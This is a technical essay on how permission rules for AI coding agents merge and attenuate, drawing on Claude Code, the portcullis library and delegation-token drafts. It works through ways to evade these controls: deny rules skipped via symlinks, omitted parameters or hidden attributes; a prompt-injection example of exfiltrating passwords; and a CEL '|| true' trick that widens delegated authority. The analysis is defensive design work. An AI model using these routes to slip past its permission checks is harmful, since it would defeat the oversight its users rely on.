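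Ask rules can also loosen a decision. In auto mode, a second AI model called the classifier reviews many actions in place of the user, and by default it blocks force pushes, which can overwrite a repository's history. According to Anthropic, if the user has a rule that asks before `git push`, Claude Code shows a prompt instead of sending the command to the classifier. The rule changes the decision for a force push from deny to ask. Most users would accept this because a person still has to approve the push, but it breaks the requirement about ask rules.

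Mods are add-ons that can approve calls after the hooks have run. On a machine with managed settings, or in a session that uses a company login, a deny rule normally still holds when a mod approves the call. In other setups, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule blocks, although adding a deny rule still never loosens permissions.

The starting permission mode has a single value, so one level's setting overrides another's. A user may choose Manual mode for all projects and then open a project whose shared settings specify `acceptEdits`. The project's setting takes precedence, and file edits that would have needed approval no longer do. Since version 2.1.257, Claude Code has ignored `bypassPermissions` in project files. It also ignores `auto` there, but then uses the built-in default instead of the user's choice. Because the built-in default for terminal sessions is now auto mode, a user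 who chose Manual could, on this description, still start in auto mode.

Other settings combine as a meet, which takes the strictest value. For example, any level can disable `bypassPermissions` mode, and a higher level that omits the setting doesn't turn the mode back on. The same product combines lists by union, the starting mode by override and some safety switches by meet. "Settings merge across levels" is too vague to test until the developer lists which method applies to each setting.

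### Modes and subagents

Several pairs of Claude Code's modes are incomparable, even though the modes appear to form a single ordering. In plan mode, the agent is supposed to explore and propose changes without making them. When auto mode is available, the classifier reviews shell commands during planning, and those it approves run without a prompt. Manual mode asks about many of the same commands. But plan mode is usually stricter about file edits, because it blocks them even if an allow rule matches.

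Manual and auto modes are also incomparable. When Claude Code enters auto mode, it suspends broad allow rules, such as one that covers every shell command. The classifier may then reject a command that such a rule allows in Manual mode. But auto mode also runs many commands that would need approval in Manual mode.

Even `bypassPermissions` mode can be stricter than Manual mode. If the agent tries to delete the user's home directory, Manual mode asks the user for approval, but in some interfaces `bypassPermissions` mode refuses immediately so that unattended sessions can continue. Anthropic (2026) made this change in October. This is the overnight-tier problem in a real product, and the same remedy would apply.

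Subagents are additional agents that the main one starts for part of a task. They follow the deny rules in the user's settings, but their permission mode depends on the main session's, as Anthropic documents:

- If the main session is in `acceptEdits`, auto or `bypassPermissions` mode, the subagent runs in that mode, whatever its own definition specifies.
- If the main session is in plan mode, the subagent normally stays in plan mode.
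- If the main session is in Manual or `dontAsk` mode, the subagent usually runs in the mode that its definition specifies.

The last case can violate attenuation. A subagent set to `acceptEdits` can edit files without asking, while a main agent in Manual mode has to ask and one in `dontAsk` mode may be refused. Since version 2.1.267, Claude Code has ignored a subagent's request for `bypassPermissions` in these sessions, which rules out the largest possible increase in permissions. A subagent's definition can also connect it to tool servers that the main session can't use.

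This may be defensible if a person wrote or approved the subagent's definition, because the extra authority then came from that person and not from the main agent. In that case, C(child) ⊆ C(parent) is the wrong formula. The limit would have to include both the parent's authority and whatever people granted separately to the child, and the specification would need to define who may make such grants.

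The first case satisfies attenuation because the subagent gets the same mode as its parent, but a developer can't use the mode setting to give the subagent less freedom. They have to restrict its tools or add deny rules instead.

### Requests that leave something out

Giving denials precedence doesn't help if the deny rule never matches. *Monotonicity and Completeness in Attribute-Based Access Control* (Crampton and Morisset, 2014) links attribute hiding to conditions that test for an attribute's absence, since a requester can meet such a condition by withholding the attribute.

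The effect of hiding a fact depends on whether the test appears in a permit rule or a deny rule. If a condition is built with "and" and "or" from tests such as "the customer's tier is gold", adding facts to a request can make it true but never false. Hiding a fact from a permit rule is therefore safe, because it can only lose the permission, but hiding one from a deny rule can avoid the denial, as with the contractor who omits their employment status. A permit rule with an "unless" clause has the same weakness, since the clause works like a deny rule.

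Claude Code has a version of this problem in its rules about tool parameters. A deny rule can match calls that start a subagent on a particular model. If a call leaves the model unset, the rule doesn't match, even if it uses a wildcard that covers every model name. A new subagent uses the main session's model by default, so a call without the parameter can start a subagent on the model that the rule denies. This happens because Claude Code compares rules with the literal input. Filling in the default before checking the rules would prevent it.

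Cedar policies can have the same flaw. Suppose a policy set permits all refunds under $500 but forbids them for customers with a gold or platinum tag. A gold customer would then get the refund only if the tag were hidden. If the permit policy also requires a gold tag, as in AWS's example, hiding the tag gains nothing. Whether a forbid policy is safe therefore depends on the permit policies around it. A policy writer can make it safe in any set by also forbidding the refund when the tag is missing, which is the condition Griesmayer and Morisset call for.

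It also matters who supplies each fact. In AWS's example, the customer's tier comes from a signed token that the language model can't change, so the agent can't hide it. But the model writes the tool's inputs, such as the order quantity and the order date used to enforce the 90-day limit on refunds. If the model supplies the wrong date, the policy may allow a refund that it should refuse, unless the refund service checks the date against its own records.

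Tschantz and Krishnamurthi (2006) set out more general requirements in *Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages*. They examine what happens when someone adds information to a request, extends a policy or divides it into parts. They call a language safe if a requester can never gain access by leaving out true information. This protects against omissions but not against false information, such as an invented order date.

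They require that adding a policy never turns a grant into a refusal. This is almost the opposite of the invariant about deny rules, and every scheme that puts deny first violates their requirement by design. Someone who has seen one permission may want to know that no other file can take it away, whereas a security administrator wants the same assurance about a prohibition. A language with both permit and deny rules can't guarantee both when the rules conflict.

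They also ask whether a reader can work out the decision of the whole from the decisions of its parts. Cedar's allow and deny are not enough for this. One policy set may deny a request because no policy matches, and another because a forbid policy matches. Both return deny, but if someone adds a matching permit policy to each, the first allows the request and the second still denies it. A tool that merges finished decisions from several levels therefore needs a third value for "no rule matched".

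### Released versions in which rules failed to apply

Two security advisories report that Claude Code failed to enforce deny rules on files reached through symbolic links. OSV's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025) covers versions before 1.0.120, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) covers versions before 2.1.7. In both cases the agent could read a file that the user had explicitly denied. The fixed versions account for symbolic links when checking deny rules.

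The release notes describe other failures. The table draws on Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) for April, *v2.1.163* for June and later notes for November.

| Release in 2026 | What the settings called for | What Claude Code did before the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1.98, April 9 | deny certain compound shell commands | asked the user |
| 2.1.98, April 9 | ask about certain compound shell commands | skipped the prompt in two modes |
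| 2.1.98, April 9 | drop an allow rule that an administrator had removed | kept applying it until a restart |
| 2.1.101, April 10 | deny a call | asked the user if a hook had returned "ask" |
| 2.1.110, April 15 | deny a call after a hook had changed its input | did not check the changed input against deny rules |
| 2.1.163, June 4 | apply the organization's permission rules | in some cases ignored them for the whole session |
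| November 6 | deny a command | asked the user if the session had an exact ask rule for it |

In the April 10 and November 6 cases, a restriction from one source weakened a stronger restriction from another, as happens under the override scheme. Deny-first merging, as specified, rules this out. A test that adds ask rules and hook results to random settings and checks that no decision becomes more permissive could have found both errors.

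The same test would miss the failures involving links. A deny rule that doesn't match leaves the decision unchanged, so the invariant about adding a deny rule still holds. A test that a denial is final could detect the problem, but only if it determines independently which file each request reaches. If it uses Claude Code's own matching function to decide which rules apply, it will repeat the error. Anthropic warns that a deny rule for a shell command covers the usual way of writing the command and isn't a security boundary around the program. It recommends a sandbox enforced by the operating system when the restriction must hold.

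The removed allow rule and the June failure have another cause. A correct merge function can still return the wrong decision if it receives an outdated or incomplete set of rules. One protection is to stop when the current rules are unavailable. In version 2.1.92, Anthropic added an option that prevents Claude Code from starting until it has fetched the organization's latest settings. The April 15 failure was a timing problem, because the system could execute a different version of a request from the one it had checked. Anthropic fixed it by checking the input again after it changed.

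These notes are brief and don't show how many users the failures affected or whether anyone exploited them. They also come from one vendor that publishes detailed release notes, so they can't show whether Claude Code has more such failures than other agents. They do show that documenting a clear precedence rule doesn't replace testing the whole path from the settings files to the agent's action.

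## When a dangerous combination triggers an extra check

Deny and ask rules apply to one action at a time. A combination rule adds a restriction only when an agent holds several capabilities together. A combination rule can break tier inclusion even when implemented correctly, because an agent that gains a capability may have to ask before doing something it used to do freely.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

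The portcullis library has a built-in rule for combining three capabilities: reading private data, reading content from untrusted sources, and sending data out. *Lattice Guard*, the overview at the top of the library's source code, credits the idea to the software developer Simon Willison, who called this combination the "lethal trifecta". Its name in portcullis is the "uninhabitable state".

An agent that can read web pages, access the user's files and send data out is exposed to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in content that the agent will read. For example, a web page might tell a coding agent to copy the user's passwords into a file and push it to a public repository. This attack fails if the agent lacks any one of the three capabilities, because it has to read the page, access the passwords and send them out.

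The rule lets an agent keep all three capabilities but requires a person to approve any attempt to send data out. In version 1.0.0, portcullis sorts eight of its twelve operations into three groups:

- private data: reading files, searching for files by name, searching their contents
- untrusted content: searching the web, fetching pages
- sending: pushing code, opening a pull request, running shell commands

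A group counts as present if any of its operations is at LowRisk or Always. When all three groups are present, the code adds an approval obligation for every sending operation that is on, but does not change the levels. This rule affects ordinary use because the library's default capability setting allows file reading, web access and pull requests, so all three groups are present.

The groups are approximate. The portcullis README lists API calls as a way to send data out, but the code has no operation for them. The Nucleus guide describes the `pr-review` profile as safe because it can't send data, but also suggests using it to post comments through GitHub's API, and a comment can contain a password. Fetching a page can leak data too, because the agent can put the data in the address it requests. These gaps weaken the protection, but the problem with tiers would be the same for any choice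 of groups.

### A lower tier that pushes without asking

Suppose tier Y can read files, fetch web pages and push code, while tier X can only read files and push.

| | Tier X | Tier Y |
|---|---|---|
| Read files | on | on |
| Fetch web pages | off | on |
| Push code | on | on |
| Decision about a push | allow | ask |

X is below Y because it has no capability that Y lacks, so tier inclusion requires X's decision about a push to be at or below Y's. Y has all three capabilities and must ask before pushing. X has only two, so it can push without asking. Allow is above ask, so this violates tier inclusion.

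Nucleus ships profiles with the same relationship. `codegen` can edit files and run shell commands but has no web access. Every permission level the guide lists is at least as high in `fix-issue`, which adds web access, pushes and pull requests. Under the rule, shell commands need approval in `fix-issue` but not in `codegen`. In the project's quickstart, even `git status`, which only reports which files have changed, needs approval in a profile that can also read files and fetch pages.

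The difference is justified because making `codegen` ask too would give its users more prompts without protecting them from hostile web pages. But this assumes that no untrusted content reaches the lower tier some other way. A repository can contain files written by strangers, and a shell with an internet connection can download pages even when the page-fetching tool is off. In Nucleus, `codegen` is meant for a virtual machine without network access, which prevents those downloads but doesn't protect against untrusted files already in the repository.

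Switching tiers can also remove a check that is still needed. If an agent in tier Y reads a hostile page and the user then moves it to tier X, the page stays in the model's context but pushing no longer triggers a check. Letting an agent in tier X push freely is reasonable only if it has not already read untrusted content.

### The README's claim and the counterexample

portcullis implements the rule as an operator, a function from settings to settings, written ν (the Greek letter nu). Take a simplified setting (c, o), where c gives the capability levels and o is the set of operations that need approval. If R(c) is the set of approvals that the rule requires for those levels, then:

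ν(c, o) = (c, o ∪ R(c))

Writing x ∧ y for the meet of x and y, the README lists three properties of ν:

- It is idempotent, so applying it twice has the same result as applying it once: ν(ν(x)) = ν(x).
- It is deflationary, so it never adds authority: ν(x) ≤ x.
- It preserves meets: ν(x ∧ y) = ν(x) ∧ ν(y).

The operator does have the first two properties, because it leaves the levels alone and only adds obligations. Preserving meets would also make it monotone, which takes one line to prove. If x ≤ y, then x ∧ y = x, and so:

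ν(x) = ν(x ∧ y) = ν(x) ∧ ν(y) ≤ ν(y)

"Nucleus" is an established term in order theory, and the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry "Nucleus" says that every nucleus is monotone. A nucleus as defined there moves elements up the order, whereas portcullis moves them down, but the proof above works in either direction.

Tiers X and Y show that ν is not monotone and so cannot preserve meets. Suppose neither tier starts with any approval obligations. Their meet is X, which ν leaves unchanged, so ν(X ∧ Y) lets the agent push freely. But ν(Y) requires the agent to ask before pushing, and a meet keeps the obligations of both settings, so ν(X) ∧ ν(Y) has X's levels and also requires the agent to ask before pushing.

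According to the March 2026 documentation for Nucleus, ν is "NOT monotone", with a proven counterexample in which the rule applies to y but not to x, and the project found this through its proofs, not its tests. This conflicts with Nucleus' *Formal Methods Plan*, which still lists monotonicity among the laws to prove. The June 2026 documentation contains both the plan and the counterexample. The list of verified claims for Nucleus includes neither monotonicity nor preservation of meets. It does include lattice laws for the capability levels, which the counterexample doesn't affect because those laws don't cover the obligations that ν adds.

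The project's short description of its counterexample fits two different situations. A model with one on/off switch for each of the three groups has eight settings and 27 ordered pairs with x ≤ y, counting each setting paired with itself. The operator fails to preserve the order in seven pairs, each of which compares the setting that has everything with one that lacks something:

- In four pairs, the lower setting can't send data. The decisions about sending are deny and ask, so tier inclusion holds. The failure is a false alarm from comparing lists of obligations.
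- In three pairs, the lower setting can send data. The decisions are allow and ask, so tier inclusion fails.

Comparing decisions removes the four false alarms, but the three real violations remain.

### Merging settings when the meet applies the rule

The results here and in the next part are original derivations from portcullis's published definitions, not findings by the Nucleus project.

In the README's first example, a developer takes the meet of a setting with itself in order to add a missing approval. This version of the meet therefore applies the rule as well. Writing it as ⊓ to distinguish it from the ordinary meet:

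x ⊓ y = ν(x ∧ y)

The result is still at or below both inputs, so this merge never adds authority. But two of the laws the README lists can fail.

One lattice law that ⊓ breaks is that the meet of a setting with itself is the same setting. For tier Y without obligations, Y ⊓ Y = ν(Y), which has an obligation that Y lacks. The README lists this law as a ∧ a = a, but its example depends on the added obligation.

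The other is associativity, which means that the grouping of a merge makes no difference. Suppose an organization and a user both choose Y, and a project chooses X:

(Y ⊓ Y) ⊓ X = X with an obligation to ask before pushing

Y ⊓ (Y ⊓ X) = X with no obligation

If the system merges the organization's and user's settings first, it adds the obligation while web access is still on. The obligation stays when the project's setting removes that access. If the system merges the user's and project's settings first, the three capabilities never occur together, so it doesn't add the obligation. A developer who regroups the merges during a routine cleanup could therefore change whether the agent asks.

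Both laws hold again if every setting passes through ν before any merging. Call a setting safe if ν leaves it unchanged, meaning it already has every approval the rule requires. The ordinary meet of two safe settings is also safe. Its levels are no higher than those of either setting, so the rule requires no approval that they lack, and the meet keeps the obligations of both. Applying ν to the meet therefore changes nothing, so ⊓ is the ordinary meet on safe settings. In the example, replacing Y with ν(Y) gives X with the obligation under either grouping.

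Developers can do this when they load settings. The architecture notes for Nucleus describe normalizing permissions with ν and only tightening them after creation. portcullis also provides a separate type, `SafePermissionLattice`, for settings that have passed through the operator. A merge function that accepts only this type would prevent the grouping problem.

Joins don't recover in the same way. Let W be a setting that can only fetch web pages. W and X are both safe. Any setting at or above both is unsafe, because it can read files, fetch pages and push, and it can't require approval for a push when X doesn't. W and X therefore have no join among the safe settings, so the safe settings are not a lattice under the original order, although the README calls them a "quotient lattice". If a tool takes the ordinary join of W and X and then applies ν, the resulting setting must ask before pushing,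 so it is no longer at least as permissive as X.

### Forcing the rule to be monotone

The closest monotone operators on either side of ν are both extreme, so replacing ν with either one would not be the small fix a developer might hope for.

A stricter operator must require approval wherever ν does, so it must make tier Y ask before pushing. If it is also monotone, tier X must ask too, because X is below Y. The same is true of any setting that can send data, since there is always a higher setting that adds whatever capabilities are missing. To find the largest monotone operator below ν, take the meet of ν(y) over every y at or above x. The result is:

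ν↓(c, o) = (c, o ∪ {push, open a pull request, run shell commands})

This operator always asks before sending, even if the agent has never had web access.

On the other side, a looser operator must let X push freely, because ν does. If it is monotone, it must let Y push freely as well. The smallest monotone operator above ν gives the join of ν(y) over every y at or below x. Two of those lower settings are enough to work it out. One is x with its web access turned off, and the other is x with everything except web access turned off. The rule doesn't apply to either of them, and their join is x. The result can't be higher than x, because ν never adds authority. Therefore:

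ν↑(c, o) = (c, o)

This operator never adds a check.

Blocking the action instead of asking about it doesn't help. Suppose a monotone operator leaves both X and W unchanged. Its result for their join, Y, must be at or above both of them, and therefore at or above Y itself. So a monotone operator that leaves each part of a dangerous combination unchanged can't restrict the whole, whether by asking, denying or turning something off.

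Always asking before sending is the easiest rule to test, and it may be acceptable for an agent that rarely sends anything. For a coding agent that runs hundreds of shell commands, it would produce too many prompts. Developers who want fewer prompts without leaving the agent unchecked have to give up tier inclusion for the final decision.

### Two invariants in place of one

What they can require instead is that capabilities rise with the tier, and that the required checks never fall as capabilities rise. If c_t gives the capability levels of tier t:

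∀ s, t: s ≤ t ⟹ c_s ≤ c_t

∀ c, c′: c ≤ c′ ⟹ R(c) ⊆ R(c′)

portcullis's rule satisfies the invariant about checks. If the lower levels include all three groups, so do the higher levels, and every sending operation that is on in the lower setting is also on in the higher one. A higher setting may therefore need more approvals but never fewer.

Together, the two invariants guarantee users less than tier inclusion does. Moving to a higher tier never turns off an operation, but the agent may have to ask before using it. A product that presents its tiers as running from cautious to trusting should tell users that adding web access can also add prompts.

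Developers can still use tier inclusion to check everything except the combination rule. Let d₀(t, a) be the decision about action a in tier t before the rule applies. The final decision is then:

d(t, a) = the lower of d₀(t, a) and ask, if a ∈ R(c_t); otherwise d₀(t, a)

If tier inclusion holds for d₀, the combination rule causes every remaining violation. Otherwise, there is some other mistake, such as a missing entry in a cautious tier's list of approvals.

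The invariant about checks can also catch errors that don't violate tier inclusion. Suppose a programmer writes the test for web access as "page fetching equals LowRisk" instead of "page fetching is at least LowRisk". An agent with fetching at LowRisk has to ask before pushing, but raising fetching to Always switches the check off. The decision about a push goes from ask to allow as the tier rises, which satisfies tier inclusion but violates the invariant about checks, because a required approval has disappeared.

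The two invariants don't guarantee that the rule protects anyone, since a rule that never requires a check satisfies both. The specification must also state that whenever all three groups are present in c, R(c) contains every sending operation that is on.

### Separation of duty

Rules of this kind are much older than AI agents. Separation of duty divides a sensitive task among several people so that, for example, nobody can both request a payment and approve it. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) places agent permissions in this tradition. In role-based access control, where users receive permissions through roles, administrators can enforce separation of duty by making two roles mutually exclusive. Kuhn worked out the conditions under which this is safe.

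Mutual exclusion forbids the combination, whereas portcullis permits it and adds a check. Forbidding it avoids the problem with tier inclusion. If no tier can include both requesting and approving payments, the combination can't change any tier's decisions, and among the remaining tiers, more roles can simply mean more permissions. However, a request-only tier and an approve-only tier then have no join, so one agent can't do the whole job, even with supervision.

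Under Nucleus's grouping, the `pr-review` and `codegen` profiles each lack one of the three capabilities, so they need no extra approvals. The `pr-approve` profile has all three, so it must ask before pushing code or running shell commands.

Dividing the work among agents reduces the number of prompts, but only if no agent can supply what another lacks. Suppose an agent with web access copies text containing hidden instructions from a hostile page into a file, and a `codegen` agent reads the file. The instructions have then reached an agent that runs shell commands without asking.

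### When separate agents combine their permissions

Least privilege means giving each user or program only the permissions its task requires. Parisel argues that this is not enough for AI agents, because agents can combine and amplify their permissions. In the theory, an agent's effective autonomy includes its own actions and those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others.

One agent may influence another if it writes to something the other reads, or if the two can communicate. To decide which of these contacts count as influence, Parisel arranges an organization's resources in a tree and defines a distance between actions. The distance is larger when the actions belong to distant parts of the organization or involve sensitive resources. A contact counts if the largest distance between the two agents' relevant actions reaches a threshold the organization has chosen.

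In one of the paper's examples, which resembles the payment case, an agent that wants access to a release writes evidence to a queue. A second agent reads the queue and decides whether to grant access. Different agents make the request and the decision, as separation of duty requires, but the requester can influence the decision by choosing the evidence. The theory flags this as decision manipulation.

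The theory also has a combination rule for single agents, which limits the distance between any two actions within an agent's effective autonomy. In the same example, an agent can write audit evidence in one division and read legal records in another. The distance between these actions is 0.875, above the limit of 0.5, so the agent fails, even though it has no contact with other agents and would pass with either permission alone.

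Parisel proves a monotonicity result in the same direction as the invariant about checks. If a group of agents counts as a collusion risk under the theory, it still counts as one after agents are added or the threshold is lowered. The argument extends to giving one agent another permission while the organization's policy stays fixed, since this can only add influence and reachable actions.

Grading each step of a task separately can miss a dangerous combination. portcullis grades a setting by how many of the three capability groups it includes: Safe for none, Low for one, Medium for two and Uninhabitable for all three. According to the README, a chain of steps gets the highest grade of any step in it. Suppose one step reads a private file, another fetches a web page and a third pushes code. If the system grades each step by the capabilities it uses, every step is Low, so the chain is also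 graded Low even though it uses all three groups. Recording which groups each step uses and taking their union gives the correct grade.

Parisel tests the theory only on an invented organization, so the paper doesn't show how often such combinations cause harm. The theory is also deliberately cautious in treating any communication channel as possible influence in both directions, and Parisel says an influence path is not evidence that data moved along it. An organization that applied the theory to many connected agents might therefore have to review a long list of harmless combinations.

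## Passing authority down a chain of agents

An agent that splits up a task often gives parts of it to other agents, along with some of its own authority, and those agents may do the same. A request to read a file or make a payment can therefore come from an agent several steps away from the person who set the task. Attenuation requires that authority never grows along the chain, and whoever runs the file or payment service needs a way to check this.

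### Why checking each link is enough

Suppose a coordinator delegates to a researcher, which delegates to a writer. As before, C(x) is the set of things that agent x may do. If C(researcher) ⊆ C(coordinator) and C(writer) ⊆ C(researcher), then C(writer) ⊆ C(coordinator), because set inclusion is transitive. The same step works for each further agent, so by induction the last agent in a chain of any length has no more authority than the first.

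A program usually can't list everything an agent may do, so it tests the written permissions instead. The argument still holds if the test is sound, meaning that it accepts a link only when the child's authority is within the parent's. A sound test may reject some valid links without weakening the guarantee, but one wrong acceptance can give extra authority to every agent further down the chain. The program also has to compare each child with its actual parent, so agents must not be able to misreport who delegated to whom.

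### Attenuating Agent Tokens

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a token format that does both jobs. The format builds on OAuth, a standard that lets software act for a user without knowing the user's password. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It is an individual submission, not a standard. The first version appeared in March 2026, and the latest, from June 15, expires on December 17. A similar draft from September, the IETF's *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), is intended to converge with it.

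Each token is a signed record of the tools an agent may call and the argument values it may use. An authorization server issues the root token to the first agent. Any holder can then use its own key to sign a token for another agent, without contacting the server. The last agent sends the whole chain of tokens with its request to an enforcement point, the component that decides whether the tool runs. The enforcement point needs only the server's public key to verify the chain.

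The enforcement point checks six invariants:

| Invariant | What it compares | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| I1: delegation authority | the child token's signer and the parent token's holder | delegating from a token that the signer doesn't hold |
| I2: depth | the position and maximum depth in child and parent | a chain longer than an earlier holder allowed |
| I3: lifetime | the issue and expiry times of child and parent | a child that outlives its parent |
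| I4: capability | the tools and argument constraints of child and parent | extra tools or looser arguments |
| I5: linkage | a fingerprint stored in the child and the parent's actual content | moving a child under a different parent |
| I6: proof of possession | the signature on the request and the last token's key | using a copied token |

I2, I3 and I4 are the comparisons that narrow authority. The other three make sure the enforcement point compares the right tokens. For example, an agent might hold two tokens with the same permissions for two different tasks. Without I5, someone could present a child of the first token as a child of the second. The child's permissions would not grow, but the request would appear under the wrong task, with the wrong approvals and records.

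A reviewer named Neil asked on the IETF's OAuth mailing list in June what stops the last agent from replaying a token from higher up the chain, since parent tokens stay valid after delegation. I6 stops this at an enforcement point, because the request must be signed with the key of the token it relies on. I6 doesn't help if another agent accepts the copied token as proof of authority without asking for that signature.

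Transitivity also lets the enforcement point skip some checks. No token may last longer than a set maximum, for which Niyikiza recommends at most 90 days, but the enforcement point has to test this only for the root:

child's expiry ≤ root's expiry ≤ root's issue time + 90 days ≤ child's issue time + 90 days

The last step depends on the rule in I3 that a child can't have an earlier issue time than its parent. If an agent could backdate a child by a month, the child could have a lifetime of about 120 days and still expire with the root.

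The lattice behind I4 consists of sets of permitted calls. C(T) contains every call, meaning a tool and its arguments, that token T allows. One token is at or below another when its set is a subset of the other's, and the empty set is at the bottom. Each delegation either leaves this set unchanged or removes calls from it, so the root token's set is the upper bound for its chain.

### When is a constraint narrower?

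Niyikiza describes I4 as the novel part of the design, since the other invariants rely on established techniques. Some comparisons are easy: a limit of $0 to $40 is narrower than one of $0 to $100. In general, a child's constraint is at least as narrow as its parent's if:

∀ v: the child's constraint accepts v ⟹ the parent's constraint accepts v

There may be infinitely many values v, so the enforcement point has to compare the constraints as written. The March version contains several cases where this is harder than it looks.

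One is file paths. In March, Niyikiza allowed patterns such as `/data/*` and compared them by the fixed text before the `*`. `/data/reports/*` counted as narrower than `/data/*` because `/data/reports/` begins with `/data/`. But the same version defined `*` as matching any characters except a path separator, so `/data/reports/*` covers `/data/reports/q3.pdf` and `/data/*` does not. The comparison therefore accepts a child that can read files its parent can't.

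This conflict is an original observation from reading the two rules together. The conflict also breaks transitivity. A coordinator with `/data/*` can't delegate the file `/data/reports/q3.pdf`, because that path doesn't match `/data/*`. But it can delegate `/data/reports/*` to a researcher, and the researcher can then delegate the file. The enforcement point would accept both links and then check the request only against the last token. An example in the March version describes `/data/*` as covering everything under `/data`, so the mistake may lie in the definition of `*`.

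The June version replaces the pattern in its examples with a list of files. It also sketches an optional path constraint that resolves steps such as `..` before comparing whole folder names. The March version of that sketch checked only whether a path began with the permitted text, so permission for `/data` would also have covered `/database/users`.

Negation reverses the usual containment check. If a parent may use any value except a and b, a child that may use any value except a has a shorter list of exclusions but more authority, because it can use b. The program has to require that the child's excluded set contains the parent's.

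Adding a condition can also widen authority. Once a token constrains any argument of a tool, every call must include exactly the arguments that the token names. Suppose a parent's token for an email tool constrains only `to`. A child token that constrains both `to` and `cc` widens authority, because every call it allows includes `cc`, which the parent's token rejects. Dropping `to` also fails, because the parent's token requires it. The child's token must therefore name the same arguments as the parent's, unless the parent's token doesn't constrain that tool.

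The last case concerns conditions written as code. The March version allowed expressions in the Common Expression Language (CEL), where `&&` means "and" and `||` means "or". CEL applies "and" before "or", which creates an opening for an attacker:

- The parent's condition is `amount < 100`.
- An honest child adds a restriction: `(amount < 100) && (region == "EU")`.
- A malicious child writes `(amount < 100) && region == "EU" || true`, which CEL reads as `((amount < 100) && region == "EU") || true`. This accepts any amount.

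Niyikiza's remedy was to require brackets around every added condition, so that an "or" inside them can't cancel the parent's limit. The enforcement point checked this by counting brackets, but the count has to skip brackets inside quoted text, which CEL treats as ordinary characters. If the quoted brackets are counted in `(s == "(") || true || (s == ")")`, one pair appears to enclose the whole condition, but CEL evaluates each "or" as outside the brackets.

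### What a cautious comparison costs

To stay sound, the draft uses simple rules about how constraints are written and rejects any constraint the rules don't cover. The rules reject most of the child constraints in this table, even though every one is narrower than its parent's.

| Version | Parent's constraint | Child's constraint | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | `not` one of a, b | `not` one of a, b, c | no |
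| both | `not_one_of` a, b | `not_one_of` a, b, c | yes |
| March | text matching `[a-z]+` | text matching `[a-c]+` | no |
| both | a number from 0 to 100 | one of 10, 20 | no |
| both | any of: exactly "pdf", exactly "csv" | exactly "pdf" | no |
| both | any of: exactly "pdf", exactly "csv" | any of: exactly "pdf" | yes |

The first two rows express the same restriction in different ways, as do the last two. A developer can sometimes avoid a rejection by rewriting the constraint. Otherwise the agent has to ask the server for a new root token, which gives up the benefit of delegating offline, or pass on more authority than the task needs. Niyikiza warns about the second outcome when depth limits are too tight, because they can push agents to reuse broad tokens. A comparison that rejects too much can therefore make a system less safe, even though every link it accepts is sound.

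The June version drops patterns, regular expressions, CEL and `not` from the core format, which makes the core easier to check. Developers can still add such constraints as registered extensions if they supply a comparison that always finishes, never accepts a child constraint wider than its parent, and gives the same answer in every implementation. The extension has to decide whether one policy is at least as strict as another, so a policy language such as Cedar doesn't qualify merely because it can decide whether a request is allowed.

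Niyikiza reports that an automated search of set-based constraints found no counterexample with up to eight constraints and eight values. Work on the numeric and structural types was still in progress in June. The draft also requires implementers to test every pairing of a parent's constraint type with a child's, which is well suited to property-based tests.

### A chain of three agents

Suppose the server gives the coordinator a root token at 9:00, and the coordinator delegates to the researcher, which delegates to the writer. The system has registered the June version's path constraint as an extension.

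| | Coordinator | Researcher | Writer, first attempt | Writer, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | read, buy, email | read, buy | read, buy | read, buy |
| Files | under `/data` | under `/data/reports` | under `/data/reports/q3` | under `/data/reports/q3` |
| Amount per purchase | $0–100 | $0–40 | $0–60 | $0–25 |
| Expires | 10:00 | 9:30 | 9:20 | 9:20 |
| Depth (maximum 2) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

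The link from coordinator to researcher passes on every row. The writer's first token fails because $60 is more than the researcher's $40. But $60 is less than the coordinator's $100, so an enforcement point that compared the writer only with the root would have missed the violation.

The researcher can sign the bad token because delegation happens without the server. The enforcement point rejects the whole chain when the writer first tries to use it, so the writer can't read files either, even though its file permissions were valid.

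With the corrected token, both links pass. If the writer then asks to read `/data/reports/q3/sales.csv` at 9:15, the enforcement point checks that request against the writer's own token and allows it. The writer can't delegate further because it has reached the maximum depth.

The $25 limit applies to each purchase, not to the total. The writer could make ten $25 purchases, spending $250, without violating any invariant, because the coordinator's token also allows each purchase. Niyikiza leaves the number and order of calls to other controls, such as rate limits. A total budget like the one in the AOS architecture would need a shared record of spending, which an enforcement point working offline from a single chain doesn't have.

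A compromised agent can also do harm by narrowing the authority it passes on. Suppose the coordinator may pay any of twenty approved suppliers, and an attacker controls both the researcher and one of the suppliers. The researcher can give the writer a token that allows payments only to that supplier, without violating any invariant. Niyikiza gives this kind of risk as one reason to limit the depth of a chain, because the system has to trust each extra agent.

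### Authority in seven dimensions

The worked example compares several quantities separately and requires each one to stay level or shrink. *Faceted Authority Attenuation* (2026) makes this structure explicit by treating an agent's authority as an element of a product lattice with seven dimensions: scope, spending, delegation depth, time, reputation, values and reversibility. When a check fails, the system can report which dimensions caused the failure. In the example, the researcher would learn that only the purchase limit was wrong. The system can also warn when an agent is approaching a limit.

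The paper describes delegation as a monotone function on this lattice and also proves that authority narrows, which monotonicity alone doesn't guarantee. A function that adds $10 to every spending limit is monotone because it keeps the limits in the same order, but it gives every child a higher limit than its parent has. Attenuation requires f(x) ≤ x, the property that makes portcullis's operator for combination rules deflationary.

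A product lattice also treats its dimensions as independent. Suppose one grant allows purchases of up to $100 from supplier A, and another allows up to $10 from supplier B. Their join allows purchases of up to $100 from either supplier, including a $100 purchase from B that neither grant allows. Delegation is unaffected because it only moves down the lattice. But a program that merged an agent's grants by taking their join would create authority that nobody had granted. Niyikiza's enforcement point avoids this by checking each request against one chain.

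### Tracing authority back to a person

Another approach is to look up delegations in a central system at the time of each request. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, store users, agents, resources and delegations as a graph. An agent may use a resource only if all three of these conditions hold:

- Some person has permission to use the resource.
- A chain of valid delegations leads from that person to the agent.
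- The agent has an active session in a scope, such as a project or department, that covers the resource.

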